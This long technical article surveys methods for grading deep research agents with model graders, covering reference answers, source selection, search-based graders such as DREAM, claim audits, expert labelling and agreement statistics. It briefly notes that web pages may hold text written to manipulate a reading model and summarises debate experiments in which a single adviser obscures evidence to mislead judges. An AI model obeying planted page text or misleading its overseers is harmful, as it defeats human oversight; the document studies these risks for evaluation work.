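The figures are balanced accuracies. On the summaries, the reference alone didn't help the grader, and adding it to the article removed 82% of the article's gain in precision (the share of the grader's complaints that are right). The share of correct sentences that the grader wrongly flagged rose from 31% to 70%. The grader probably compared the two summaries because that is easier than searching the article, and so objected to every sentence the reference didn't contain.

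On the single-answer questions, the grader did better with the reference than with the source. Part of the gain arises because a correct answer repeats the reference, but the grader also caught slightly more of the wrong answers (88% with the reference, 85% with the source). Each of the two results comes from one dataset, though the pattern was the same in three runs of each.

For a question like those in BrowseComp, then, the grader should have the answer key. Research reports are more like the summaries. If the reference for the Larkfield Bridge question leaves out the diversion for lorries, a grader checking for errors may mark down an accurate paragraph about it just for going beyond the reference. A nugget list is less risky because the grader uses it only to look for missing points.

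Showing the grader the question can have a similar effect. On the single-answer questions, a blind grader that saw the question flagged 54% of correct answers, compared with 20% for one that saw only the answer. The question may have led the grader to guess an answer and mark down anything different. This explanation is uncertain because the two prompts also differed in wording.

### Which parts of the source to include

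A deep research agent can retrieve hundreds of pages, too much for a grader to read for every claim. Kumar and colleagues found that a small part of the source may be enough. On 166 answers from retrieval-augmented systems, they gave the grader only the three source sentences closest to each claim, or 11% of the source. The grader found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, enough to miss the threshold the researchers had set.

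The choice of sentences matters a lot. Removing those closest sentences and keeping the other 89% nearly tripled false alarms. With no source, the grader raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer. The correct source cut this to 7.5, but a source of the same length from a different question increased it to 20.9. Mixing the correct source with up to ten irrelevant documents did less damage, lowering recall by 2 to 5 points.

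This suggests a workable procedure for long reports. For each claim, the evaluator picks the few closest passages from everything the agent retrieved, numbers them, and requires the grader to cite the passage that each complaint is based on. In the same experiment, numbering the sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 and lowered recall by half a point. Asking the grader to restate the source in its own words before judging made it less accurate.

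But the sources in that experiment were a few retrieved passages already on the right subject. Picking three sentences from 200 web pages is a separate search problem, and a mistake there leaves the grader with the wrong evidence. An evaluator can check the selection by regrading a sample of claims with the full pages.

### Sending the grader's complaints back to the agent

Developers also use graders to improve reports, by asking the agent to revise its work in response to the complaints. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. The responses met 84% of the requirements at the start. After one round of revision the results were as follows:

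| What the responding model received | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Complaints from a blind grader | 70% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Complaints from an informed grader | 88% |
| An exact list of the failed requirements | 90% |

In response to the blind grader's complaints, the model met 90 requirements that it had missed but broke 331 that it had already met. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met kept falling over three rounds, from 85% to 68%.

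This blind grader hadn't seen the instruction, which is unusual. In a more realistic version, the grader saw the user's request without the requirements, as if those were in a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and the revised responses still lost 8 points. So a grader for a deep research agent also needs to see any instructions the agent was given, such as a word limit or a rule to use only official sources.

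On the single-answer questions, feedback from a blind grader, which saw the question but not the source, lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, about as much as simply telling the model to revise (3.0 points). Feedback from a grader that had the source raised accuracy by only 1.3 points when the grader was Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by 15.7 points when it was Claude Haiku 4.5. The source makes useful feedback possible, but the grader must also use it well.

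### Five ways to equip a grader

The earlier bridge answer omits the reopening date, cites the wrong page for the funding and gives an outdated repair cost. The table shows which of these faults a competent grader could catch, depending on what it is given besides the user's question.

| The grader has | Missing reopening date | Bad funding citation | Outdated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | Yes | No | Only from memory |
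| A reference answer | Yes | No | Yes, if the reference is up to date |
| The cited pages | Yes | Yes | No, the newspaper gives the same figure |
| The full trajectory | Yes | Yes | Only if the agent came across the new figure |
| A search tool | Yes | Only if it also opens the cited page | Yes, if it finds the new figure |

A grader that reads only the report can judge its clarity, its structure and whether it covers what the user asked for. This option takes the least work and is the easiest to repeat, and the evaluator can also give the grader a rubric or a list of nuggets.

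The cited pages are enough for checking citations, but they don't show what the agent left out. If the agent had also opened the council's 2025 minutes and ignored them, every sentence would still match its source. The trajectory would show this, and also that the agent had the award list it should have cited for the funding.

A trajectory has gaps too. Some logs keep only the addresses and snippets of pages, so the grader can't see what the agent read. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log may also omit the state of the outside world, such as what a live web page now contains. A trajectory also can't include a page the agent never found, so if the agent missed the 2025 minutes, nothing in the trajectory will contradict its mistake.

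Only a grader with outside information can catch that kind of error. The evaluator can supply the information in a reference answer or let the grader look for it.

### DREAM, a grader that searches

Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, argue that a grader needs abilities similar to those of the agent it grades, because a grader that can't search, compare sources or find out what has changed can't judge whether a deep research agent did these things well. They call this principle "capability parity". But DREAM uses the simplest grader that can do each job, so a language model without tools scores the writing.

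Before DREAM reads any report, an agent searches for current information on the question and writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions about facts the report should contain. The agent also writes harder questions about the reasoning, each with a plan for checking the answer against outside sources. When people rated these criteria, searching improved the ratings for verifiability the most. For the factual checklist, that rating rose from 0.75 to 0.91 out of 1.

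A separate procedure checks whether the report's claims are true, whatever they cite:

1. A model extracts the 30 claims that matter most to the question.
2. For each claim, it writes search queries that don't contain the claimed answer. To check "inflation dropped to 2%", it might search for "current inflation rate", so that the results aren't biased towards 2%.
3. It reads the results once for passages that support the claim and again for passages that contradict it.
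4. It labels the claim supported, partially supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

The score is (supported + ½ × partially supported) / (supported + partially supported + contradicted). Unverifiable claims don't count. If a report has 12 supported claims, 4 partially supported, 4 contradicted and 10 unverifiable, it scores 14/20, or 70%. Counting the unverifiable claims as failures would give 14/30, or 47%. An agent could keep a high score while making many unverifiable claims, so their share should be reported with the score.

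Ben Avraham and colleagues tested DREAM against the measures in DeepResearch Bench. For the test with outdated reports, they chose 20 questions whose answers change quickly, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States. The same agent wrote three reports on each question, one with current information, one with search results only up to January 2025, and one with search results only up to January 2024. In the table, the comprehensiveness and insight scores come from DeepResearch Bench, where 50 means as good as the reference report.

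| Information up to | DREAM checklist | Comprehensiveness | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 79.35 | 50.02 | 50.54 |
| January 2025 | 44.80 | 50.04 | 48.78 |
| January 2024 | 22.34 | 44.81 | 41.68 |

On a question about the TikTok ban, DeepResearch Bench's comprehensiveness score didn't change when the report was almost a year out of date. One of its criteria was whether the report identified the law behind the ban, which an old report could do. DREAM's checklist included whether the report gave the current deadline, 23 January 2026. On a question about the current pope and his policies, the reports with old information scored zero on DREAM's checklist, while their comprehensiveness scores rose from 48 to 54 and then 56.

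The researchers chose questions whose answers change and wrote the checklists from current web pages, so DREAM was almost bound to do well on this test. The failure of the fixed criteria is more informative. Much of DREAM's advantage comes from having a fresh checklist, and an evaluator could get the same benefit by having people update a nugget list. DREAM's checklists also go out of date. One item checks for a statement that about 31 days remain until the TikTok deadline, which was true only in late December 2025.

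To test fact-checking, the researchers wrote 15 pairs of true and false claims and gave every claim a page that supported it. One false claim, with a 2019 study as its source, was that 46% of bitcoin transactions are illegal. The true version put illicit activity at under 1% of cryptocurrency volume. As the researchers replaced more of the true claims with false ones, FACT, the citation measure in DeepResearch Bench, stayed at about 100%, while DREAM's score fell almost in proportion to the share of false claims.

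FACT worked as intended here, since every citation supported its claim. The test is weaker evidence that a grader has to search to catch such errors, because many of the false claims are famous myths that a good model could reject from memory, such as a staged moon landing or people living alongside dinosaurs. The researchers didn't compare DREAM with the same model without search. A few of the "false" claims are hedged opinions, including one that warming "may not be as catastrophic as models predict", and it isn't clear that a page could refute them.

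In a third test, the researchers planted faulty reasoning, such as circular arguments, in reports on 10 questions. DREAM's reasoning score fell by about 40% and DeepResearch Bench's score by about 9%, with several of the faulty reports scoring higher than the sound ones. The difference is large, though it comes from only 10 pairs of reports.

### What can go wrong when the grader searches

A grader that searches can find the wrong page. An experiment by Kumar et al., which used a source from a different question, suggests that the grader then raises more false alarms than it would with no source. You et al. list related failures, including checking the wrong claim, relying on weak search results and misreading what a tool returns. If the grader stores a mistaken finding and reuses it, the error spreads to later claims. Web pages may also contain text written to manipulate a model that reads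 them.

The search can also return the same wrong page that misled the agent. Suppose the grader uses the neutral query "Larkfield Bridge repair cost". If the 2024 newspaper article still ranks first, the grader will read that the cost is £40 million and mark the claim as supported. Neutral wording doesn't prevent this, because the agent and the grader use the same search engine.

The grader and the agents may also have similar biases if they run on related models. DREAM normally runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agent that led most of its results ran on Claude Opus 4.6. To test whether this mattered, Ben Avraham and colleagues replaced the grader's model with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5. The three agents kept the same order on every measure except writing quality, which is some evidence against favouritism towards related models. But they didn't vary the search engine, so the test can't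 show whether the same pages misled both the agents and the grader.

Evaluators can reduce this risk by giving the grader a different search engine from the agent's and telling it to look for official sources and the newest version of any figure. They also need to tell the grader when the agent ran. If the council announced the £62 million figure a week after the agent wrote its report, the agent couldn't have found it, so the error isn't evidence of how well it searched.

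Searching also takes time and money. If DREAM sends two queries for each of 30 claims, one report takes 60 searches and 100 reports take 6,000, and a model still has to read the results. Checklists take less time and money because the agent builds each one once and uses it for every report on that question, whereas it has to fact-check each report separately.

Results are also harder to reproduce because the web changes between gradings. Evaluators should save the pages the grader finds so that they can grade two agents on the same evidence. *CompareDR* similarly reuses its verification findings when it grades each pair of reports twice, once in each order.

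It isn't clear how often searching makes a grader better. You et al. compared five graders that use tools or several checking steps with three ordinary models trained to reason about answers. On RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs covering chat, mathematics, code and safety, the best of the five scored 83.7%, but the other four scored between 50.2% and 66.9%, below all three ordinary models (70.4% to 73.9%). On JudgeBench, which tests for objectively correct answers, the best ordinary model was slightly ahead, at 67.7% against 66.7%. The graders ran on different underlying models, so the differences may not come only from the extra checking. Most of these questions also don't require current information from the web, so the results are weak evidence about grading research reports, where a grader often can't settle a claim without looking it up.

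For deep research, it makes sense to use a searching grader for claims whose truth could have changed or that can't be checked against the agent's own pages, and a cheaper informed grader for the rest.

### Graders that decide from their own notes

A research report and its sources can be too long to grade in one go, so evaluators often have one model call read the material and write notes, and another read the notes and decide. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, tested this in August with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as graders. The test used 1,500 pairs of answers for which people had already picked a winner. Each model judged every pair with four methods and in both orders, for a total of 24,000 judgments.

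| Method | Agreement with people, Claude | Agreement with people, GPT-5 | Tokens written per judgment, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the answers and choose | 75.3% | 75.8% | 1,279 |
| List criteria and evidence, then choose, in one call | 76.0% | 75.6% | 1,864 |
| Write notes on both answers, then choose from the notes alone | 71.7% | 70.0% | 4,183 |
| Write notes on each answer separately, then choose from the notes alone | 67.3% | 69.2% | 6,825 |

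Listing the evidence did no harm as long as the grader could still see the answers when it decided. When it had only its notes, its agreement with people was 4 to 6 points lower than when it listed the evidence in one call. It was also less consistent. When the answers swapped places, Claude changed its verdict in 10.9% of comparisons with the standard method and 18.9% with notes alone. For GPT-5, the rate rose from 8.3% to 15.9%. Agreement fell in all three datasets, and the less accurate methods also cost more.

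The notes probably leave out distinctions that matter, and a grader can't recover them without going back to the answers. Singh acknowledges that the experiment changed several things at once, since deciding from notes also adds an extra call and separates reading from choosing. The experiment measured agreement with people's preferences, which aren't always correct. The answers were also short, with a typical pair containing 1,000 to 3,100 characters. With a 9,000-word report, notes would leave out more, but a grader reading the whole report might also overlook more, and the experiment doesn't show which loss is larger.

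This result fits with Kumar and colleagues' finding that exact sentences from the source worked almost as well as the full source, while a restatement made the grader worse. Evaluators can shorten the grader's reading by selecting passages, but they should be wary of summaries. If they do use notes, the final grader should still have the report and be able to look up the passages. *CompareDR* has its grader compare readability directly from the two reports, since notes would lose most of what matters for that judgment.

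### Ruling on a debate without the text

Before deep research agents existed, researchers studied graders who couldn't read the source to learn how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had human judges answer questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers and could reveal short quotations, which software verified. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 52% of the errors with a single adviser, the relevant evidence had been obscured by the adviser.

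*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested the same idea with language models as debaters. Language-model judges scored 48% with no help, 54% with a single adviser and 76% with a debate. A model that could read the story scored 92.5%. Checked quotations therefore made up for much of what the judges lost by not reading the story, mainly when an opponent supplied the quotations that the other side left out. A deep research report is closer to the single-adviser setup, because the agent chooses which evidence to cite. But the agent doesn't usually try to mislead, so these experiments were a harsher test.

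Some of the benefit of debate may come from getting pieces of the hidden text to the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included tasks in mathematics and other subjects where there was no article to hide, and debate helped less on those tasks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied code and logic problems where the judge could see everything. Adding a critic improved the judge's scores by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and did nothing for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just accepting them. One critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

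People seem to gain more from debate than models do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one adviser, whether they had started with mainstream or sceptical views. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested claims about little-known science and technology and gave the debaters no hidden text. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. Evaluators should therefore give a model grader the source passages, if they can, before adding a debate.

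## Checking claims for truth and checking the grader against people

Citation checks can't catch errors that come from the sources themselves, so evaluators also check claims against outside evidence. They then have to test the grader, usually by comparing its judgments with those of experts, who also make mistakes.

### Supported but false, true but unsupported

*AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 230 financial questions from real users, includes an example of a false claim that the agent's source supported. A user asked about chapter 2 of Benjamin Graham's *The Intelligent Investor*. The agent wrote that inflation averaged roughly 3% a year from 1915 to 1970, repeating a figure from reading notes it had retrieved. The book gives a historical average of about 2.5%, and 3% was its assumption about the future.

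A claim can also be true but unsupported by the agent's sources. Another agent correctly explained that a company's cost of capital includes both the interest lenders charge and the return investors demand, but this was not in anything it had retrieved. It had presumably relied on the model's memory.

Sources can also go out of date. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) discusses the claim that ADHD medication doesn't raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with abstracts, labels it true because one study found no increase. A 2024 study with longer follow-up reported a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. That may not refute the claim, since newer research also counts conditions such as high blood pressure. But a report citing only the older study would pass a citation check while leaving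 out a finding that a patient would want to know.

### A two-stage audit

Zhou and colleagues check each claim against the trajectory and against outside evidence, and record the two results separately:

1. A model extracts the factual claims from the answer, each with one value, event, attribution or mechanism. It leaves out forecasts, opinions and recommendations.
2. An auditing agent searches the whole trajectory for support. Tool results, retrieved text and calculations from retrieved numbers count as support, but the agent's own reasoning doesn't.
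3. The auditor decides whether the claim is true. It reuses reliable material from the trajectory and searches for more if that isn't enough. It has to open a page before relying on it, and it calls a claim refuted only if the evidence explicitly conflicts with it.
4. Before a refuted claim costs the agent any points, a further check compares the evidence with the full answer, in case the extracted claim distorted the answer's meaning.

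The second step is broader than a citation check, because support can come from any page the agent retrieved, cited or not. The results combine as follows:

| Does the trajectory support it? | Is it true? | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any verdict | Grounded | Inflation averaged 3% (false) |
| No | Yes | Verified but ungrounded | The definition of cost of capital |
| No | Can't tell | Unverified | Prime property yields 5–5.5% when interest rates are high |
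| No | No | Hallucinated | Pop Mart's shares are up 16.6% this year (they were down about 17%) |

A simpler audit would stop after checking the trajectory and call every unsupported claim a hallucination. The 18 agents in the benchmark, each a model combined with a harness (the program that runs it and supplies its tools), show how badly that would work. Here are two of them:

| Agent | Claims per answer | Grounded | Verified but ungrounded | Unverified | Hallucinated | Answers with a hallucination |
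|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on Codex CLI | 32 | 83.8% | 14.8% | 1.4% | 0.03% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi | 127 | 96.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 41.7% |

The simpler audit would flag 16.2% of GPT-6 Astra's claims. Most of the flagged claims are true (14.8% of all its claims), so 91% of the flags would be false alarms. The share of false alarms would be 43% for DeepSeek and in between for the other 16 agents. The simpler audit would also rank DeepSeek as more reliable than GPT-6 Astra, although DeepSeek hallucinated far more often. DeepSeek's hallucination rate per claim is about 20 times higher, and its answers are about four times as long, which gives them more chances to contain an error.

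Agents also answer easy questions from memory more often than hard ones. On the two easier question levels, an average of 36% of claims were true but ungrounded, compared with 13% to 16% on the two harder levels. Checking claims only against the trajectory would therefore wrongly flag true claims most often on easy questions.

The hallucination rate leaves out errors that the agent copied from a source, such as the inflation figure. For some agents, these are almost as common as hallucinations. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code made 40 grounded claims that the auditor refuted and about 50 hallucinated ones. The benchmark deducts points for copied errors, but a reader who sees only the hallucination rate would underestimate how many false claims the answers contain.

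The audit also depends on complete records. For two commercial products, the researchers had only partial trajectories, and the auditor found support for 12% of one product's claims and 1% of the other's. Missing records probably explain much of these low rates.

Adding the audit, which deducts points for factual errors, changed the ranking. DeepSeek on Pi came first on rubric scores alone, but it lost 7.58 points in the audit and fell to fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex CLI lost only 0.27 and rose from fifth to first. The new top three were within 0.6 points of one another, so their exact order means little, but DeepSeek's deduction was much larger than those gaps. When the two scoring methods disagreed about which of two answers was better, experts agreed with the audited scores 66.1% of the time and with the rubric scores 19.9% of the time.

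### Experts working alone

Evaluators usually test a fact-checking model by comparing its verdicts with experts' labels. Huang and colleagues also tested the experts. They recruited PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory, each with at least one first-author, peer-reviewed paper. Each student wrote six research questions in their own field, and deep research agents answered them. The student then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking and checked about 40 claims from each.

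The researchers already knew the answers for about a quarter of the claims. A few of these were narrow facts that the cited source clearly supported, but most were real sentences in which the researchers had planted an error. For example, a report on farm soils had estimated about one antibiotic resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells, and they changed this to one per 300. In another sentence, they swapped the findings of two papers. The students knew that the work included hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

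The students got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Of the 143 hidden claims in the final test set, 120 contained planted errors, so marking every claim "unsupported" would have scored 84%. The students evidently accepted many false claims. They would probably do better on an ordinary report, since only 27% of the other claims in the test set were unsupported. But a benchmark with labels like these would penalise a good fact-checker for finding errors that the experts had missed.

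### Labels that models can challenge

Huang and colleagues' solution, which they call Audit-then-Score, treats the experts' labels as a first draft:

1. Experts label every claim, and these labels become the first version of the benchmark.
2. A fact-checking model, the challenger, checks the same claims. Where it disagrees with a label, it submits its verdict with evidence.
3. An auditor, here the original expert, compares the challenger's case with the reasons for the existing label and changes the label only if the challenger's case is stronger.
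4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and only then does the challenger receive a score.

After the unaided round, the researchers ran three more rounds of auditing, each with a stronger challenger. The last two rounds used DeepFact-Eval, a fact-checking agent they had built.

| Round | Challenger | Experts' accuracy on hidden claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
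|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The three audits together took about half as much expert time as the first labelling. The experts saw the same claims again in each round, so part of the improvement may come from taking a second look. The study had no group that rechecked its labels without a model's help, so it can't separate the effect of the second look from the effect of the model.

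In a replay of the data, auditing a random 75% of the disputes reached 89.5%, almost as high as auditing all of them. An evaluator on a tight budget can therefore leave some disputes unaudited.

### Whether the labels drift towards the models

In this procedure, a dispute starts only when a model disagrees with a label, so every change replaces an expert's verdict with a model's. If the expert and the model make the same mistake, nobody rechecks the claim. In the first audit, both were wrong on 11.2% of the hidden claims, and the expert corrected none of them.

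The challengers can also influence the benchmark that later ranks them. DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark, against 69.1% for the best competing system with the same underlying model. The experts had read DeepFact-Eval's arguments in two rounds, but never the competitor's. This may have helped DeepFact-Eval, although other evidence suggests it really is better. On ExpertQA, a separate set of expert-labelled answers, experts reviewed 30 claims on which DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the original label. They saw neither verdict, and they agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28.

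Huang and colleagues intend to have models audit most future updates, which makes their two proposed safeguards important. They keep testing the labels against the hidden claims, and they plan to have experts audit the labels again whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts. The hidden claims are good at revealing careless auditing, but they consist of planted errors and narrow facts. The labels are more likely to drift on contested questions, such as how to weigh an old study against a new one, where no one can write a hidden claim with a certain answer.

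Evaluators can reduce the risk by using challenger models from several developers and rechecking a random sample of the labels that no model disputed. They can also publish each system's score against both the original and the revised labels. If one system gains much more from the revisions than its competitors do, somebody should read the disputes it won. Despite these risks, the expert-revised labels are probably much better than the originals, because the experts missed many errors on their own.

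### Measuring agreement between a grader and people

To validate a grader, the evaluator has people score a sample of answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, then compares the two sets. The simplest comparison, the percentage of matching verdicts, can mislead. If 95% of an agent's citations are sound, a grader that approves every citation will match a careful person 95% of the time without detecting any faults.

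Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would match if each gave verdicts at random in that rater's usual proportions. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the grader that approves everything gets.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o's grades with those of NIST assessors. Both judged 6,742 pairs of a sentence and the passage it cited as full, partial or no support, and they gave the same grade 56% of the time.

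| Grade | Assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 41% | 46% |
| Partial support | 25% | 36% |
| No support | 35% | 18% |

Chance agreement is 0.41 × 0.46 + 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.35 × 0.18 ≈ 0.34, so κ is (0.56 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.33, which is fairly weak agreement. GPT-4o was also more lenient, giving "no support" about half as often as the assessors did.

When agreement is low, either GPT-4o or the assessors may be wrong. Thakur and colleagues had another person judge afresh 537 pairs on which the two had disagreed. On the pairs that assessors had graded from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. Assessors sometimes overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o tended to grade passages as partial support when they shared only a theme with the sentence. One person's judgments of disputed cases can't establish that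 GPT-4o was the better judge overall, but they suggest that the assessors' labels were far from perfect.

A second model is a poor substitute for that person. Llama 3.1 405B judged the same disputed pairs and agreed much more with GPT-4o (κ = 0.60) than with the assessors (κ = −0.20). The two models may share biases, such as a tendency to choose partial support.

The agreement between two people is a useful yardstick for the grader. In *AgenticFinBench*, two financial experts labelled each sampled claim without knowing which model had written it, and a third resolved disagreements. The table compares the auditor's agreement with the final labels and the experts' agreement with each other:

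| Task | Auditor and final labels | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Does the trajectory support the claim? | 92.3% (κ = 0.81) | 93.1% (κ = 0.86) |
| Is the claim true? | 91.6% (κ = 0.82) | 90.3% (κ = 0.81) |

The auditor agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other, so a better model could improve little on this measure. The sample for the second row contained only unsupported claims, which is sensible because the auditor's verdict matters most for those.

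Evaluators who only need to know which agent is better can check whether people and the grader put the agents in the same order. In TREC 2024, people and GPT-4o agreed weakly on single sentences, but their rankings of the 45 submissions had a Kendall's τ above 0.79, which means they put about nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order. Nugget scores show the same pattern. Errors on single items partly cancel out over many questions, and a grader that is too generous to every agent doesn't change their order. But its scores can't support a claim such as "80% of this agent's citations are sound".

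### Long reports

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested whether model graders can accurately judge long documents. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, has 1,944 grading tasks, with documents averaging 9,250 tokens, compared with under 500 in earlier tests of graders. On most tasks, accuracy is the share of document pairs that the grader puts in the same order as human experts.

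The best of 32 combinations of model and instructions, Qwen3-Max with reference material, reached 67.4%, and the average was 56.4%. Two of the datasets consist of deep research reports. One has 200 Chinese reports from DeepResearch Bench in plain text, and the other has 640 Chinese and English reports in their original layout.

| Average accuracy of the graders | No rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
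| DeepResearch Bench reports | 54.8% | 70.8% |
| Reports with original layout | 41.8% | 47.9% |

Scores below 50% don't mean that the graders did worse than a coin toss, because experts could rate two reports as equal, and the grader then had to call a tie too. The researchers also counted a task as failed if the material was too long for the model or the model refused to grade it, as happened with some questions on criminal law. Experts also disagree with each other, so graders can't be expected to reach 100%. In *AgenticFinBench*, for example, two experts choosing the better of two answers agreed only 71% of the time. The subjects differ, so the comparison is rough, but the 70.8% for graders with a rubric may be close to what another person would achieve.

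The graders can overrate long reports. One user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly on general simulation topics, with a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A rubric criterion on how the report handled the orientation might have prevented this.

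The graders in this test included GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, and newer models may do better. Evaluators should repeat the check with the grader they plan to use, on reports as long as the ones they will grade.

### Asking whether a score looks reasonable

Some evaluators show people the grader's verdict and reasoning and ask whether the verdict seems right. This is much quicker than having people score independently, and it tends to produce high agreement rates. It is a weak test because reviewers can easily accept a plausible argument, and whatever the grader overlooked will be missing from it.

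The breakdown of Huang and colleagues' first audit shows how large the effect can be. They published how often the expert was right before and after seeing the model's case, and how often the model was right. Treating each verdict as either "supported" or "unsupported", those figures give three different results for the same model on the same hidden claims:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement with experts before they saw its verdicts | 56% |
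| Agreement with experts after they saw its verdicts and evidence | 81% |
| True accuracy | 73% |

Asking the experts afterwards would have overstated the model's accuracy by 8 points. The model was wrong on 27% of the claims, and the experts ended up wrong on about half of those. In most of those cases the experts had already made the same mistake, and in the rest they gave up a correct answer because of the model. The independent comparison understated the model's accuracy because unaided experts missed so many errors. Only the hidden claims with known answers measured it correctly.

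About a month later, the researchers showed the experts the hidden claims again, this time with the correct verdicts and an explanation of how they had made each one. The experts confirmed 99.3% of the verdicts, though they had found only 60.8% of them on their own. Confirming an answer is much easier than finding it, so a high approval rate is weak evidence that reviewers checked carefully.

Seeing a model's grade influences assessors even when no reasoning comes with it. In TREC 2024, assessors saw only GPT-4o's grade on 14 other topics. Exact agreement rose from 56% to 72%, and κ from about 0.33 to 0.57. Some of the difference may come from the topics, but Thakur and colleagues found that assessors who could see the grade tended to go along with it unless it was obviously wrong.

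A sounder test has two of the same people label each claim without seeing the grader's verdict. The evaluator records those labels, then shows them the grader's evidence so they can correct their mistakes. The sample should include some planted errors to show how many the reviewers and the grader each catch. With 200 claims and agreement of about 90%, the measured agreement is accurate to within about 4 percentage points, which is enough to detect a bad grader.

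### Scoring reports one at a time or side by side

A grader can score each report separately or choose the better of two. *CompareDR* gives the example of two reports on Japan's market for elderly consumers. One estimates total demand up to 2050 and tests how much the estimate depends on its assumptions. The other divides older people into groups and describes what each might buy. Both cover the subject, so they might get the same score when graded separately, even if one would be more useful to a particular reader.

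*CompareDR* uses both single-report scoring and side-by-side comparison for its 40 tasks. Graders score each report from 1 to 5 on whether it does what the user asked. They compare reports side by side on reasoning, on how well the findings fit together and on almost all aspects of readability. They judge evidence both ways. A statistical model turns the comparisons into a score for each report, which estimates how it would fare against the other reports on the same question.

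One test used 119 revised reports, for which people had confirmed whether each revision made the report better, worse or neither. The combined method scored 64.2% on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three verdicts. Scoring the reports one at a time on the same aspects reached 37.8%. A scale from 1 to 5 is probably too coarse to register a modest improvement, since a report can improve and still score a 4.

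The combined method also agreed with people's overall preference on 69 of 80 pairs of reports (κ = 0.75). The people didn't know which system had written each report, and the pairs included both close and lopsided comparisons. With only 80 pairs, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 92%.

The order of the reports affects comparisons, as Singh's experiment showed. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of two medical reviews, GPT-5.2 contradicted its earlier choice on 55.6% of pairs, and Kimi K2.6 did on 23.3%. The evaluator therefore has to run every comparison in both orders.

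Comparing many systems in pairs also takes more verdicts than scoring each report separately. Nine reports on each question make 36 pairs, so *CompareDR*'s 323 comparison criteria require 323 × 36 × 2 = 23,256 verdicts, while its 776 criteria for single reports require 776 × 9 = 6,984. Scores from comparisons depend on which systems are included, so adding a weak one can raise the others' scores. A report can also win a comparison and still be bad.

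These drawbacks matter less when an evaluator is testing two versions of one agent, because each question then has only one pair of reports, which the grader reads twice. Side-by-side comparison is usually the better choice here, along with a few pass-or-fail criteria, including the claim audit, to show whether either version is good enough to use.

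## Comparing open-ended search with a fixed number of rounds

Suppose the version of an agent with open-ended search beats the version with a fixed number of rounds. The winner searched more often, read more text, saw more results before writing its later queries and chose when to stop. Any of these differences could explain the win, and each would lead a developer to a different decision. If the extra text explains it, for example, fetching 30 pages at once would be more efficient than searching six times. An evaluator can separate the explanations by running a few more conditions on the same questions.

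### Four conditions and a control

The table uses three rounds and five passages per round, but other numbers would work too.

| Condition | What the agent does | Passages read |
|---|---|---|
| One round | Searches once and answers | 5 |
| Exactly three rounds (fixed-round baseline) | Searches three times, even if it could answer sooner | 15 |
| At most three rounds (search cap) | Stops when it likes, but after three rounds at the latest | 5 to 15 |
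| Open-ended search | Stops when it likes, within a generous overall limit | Varies |
| One large round (control) | Searches once and gets as many passages as three rounds return | 15 |

| Comparison | What a difference shows |
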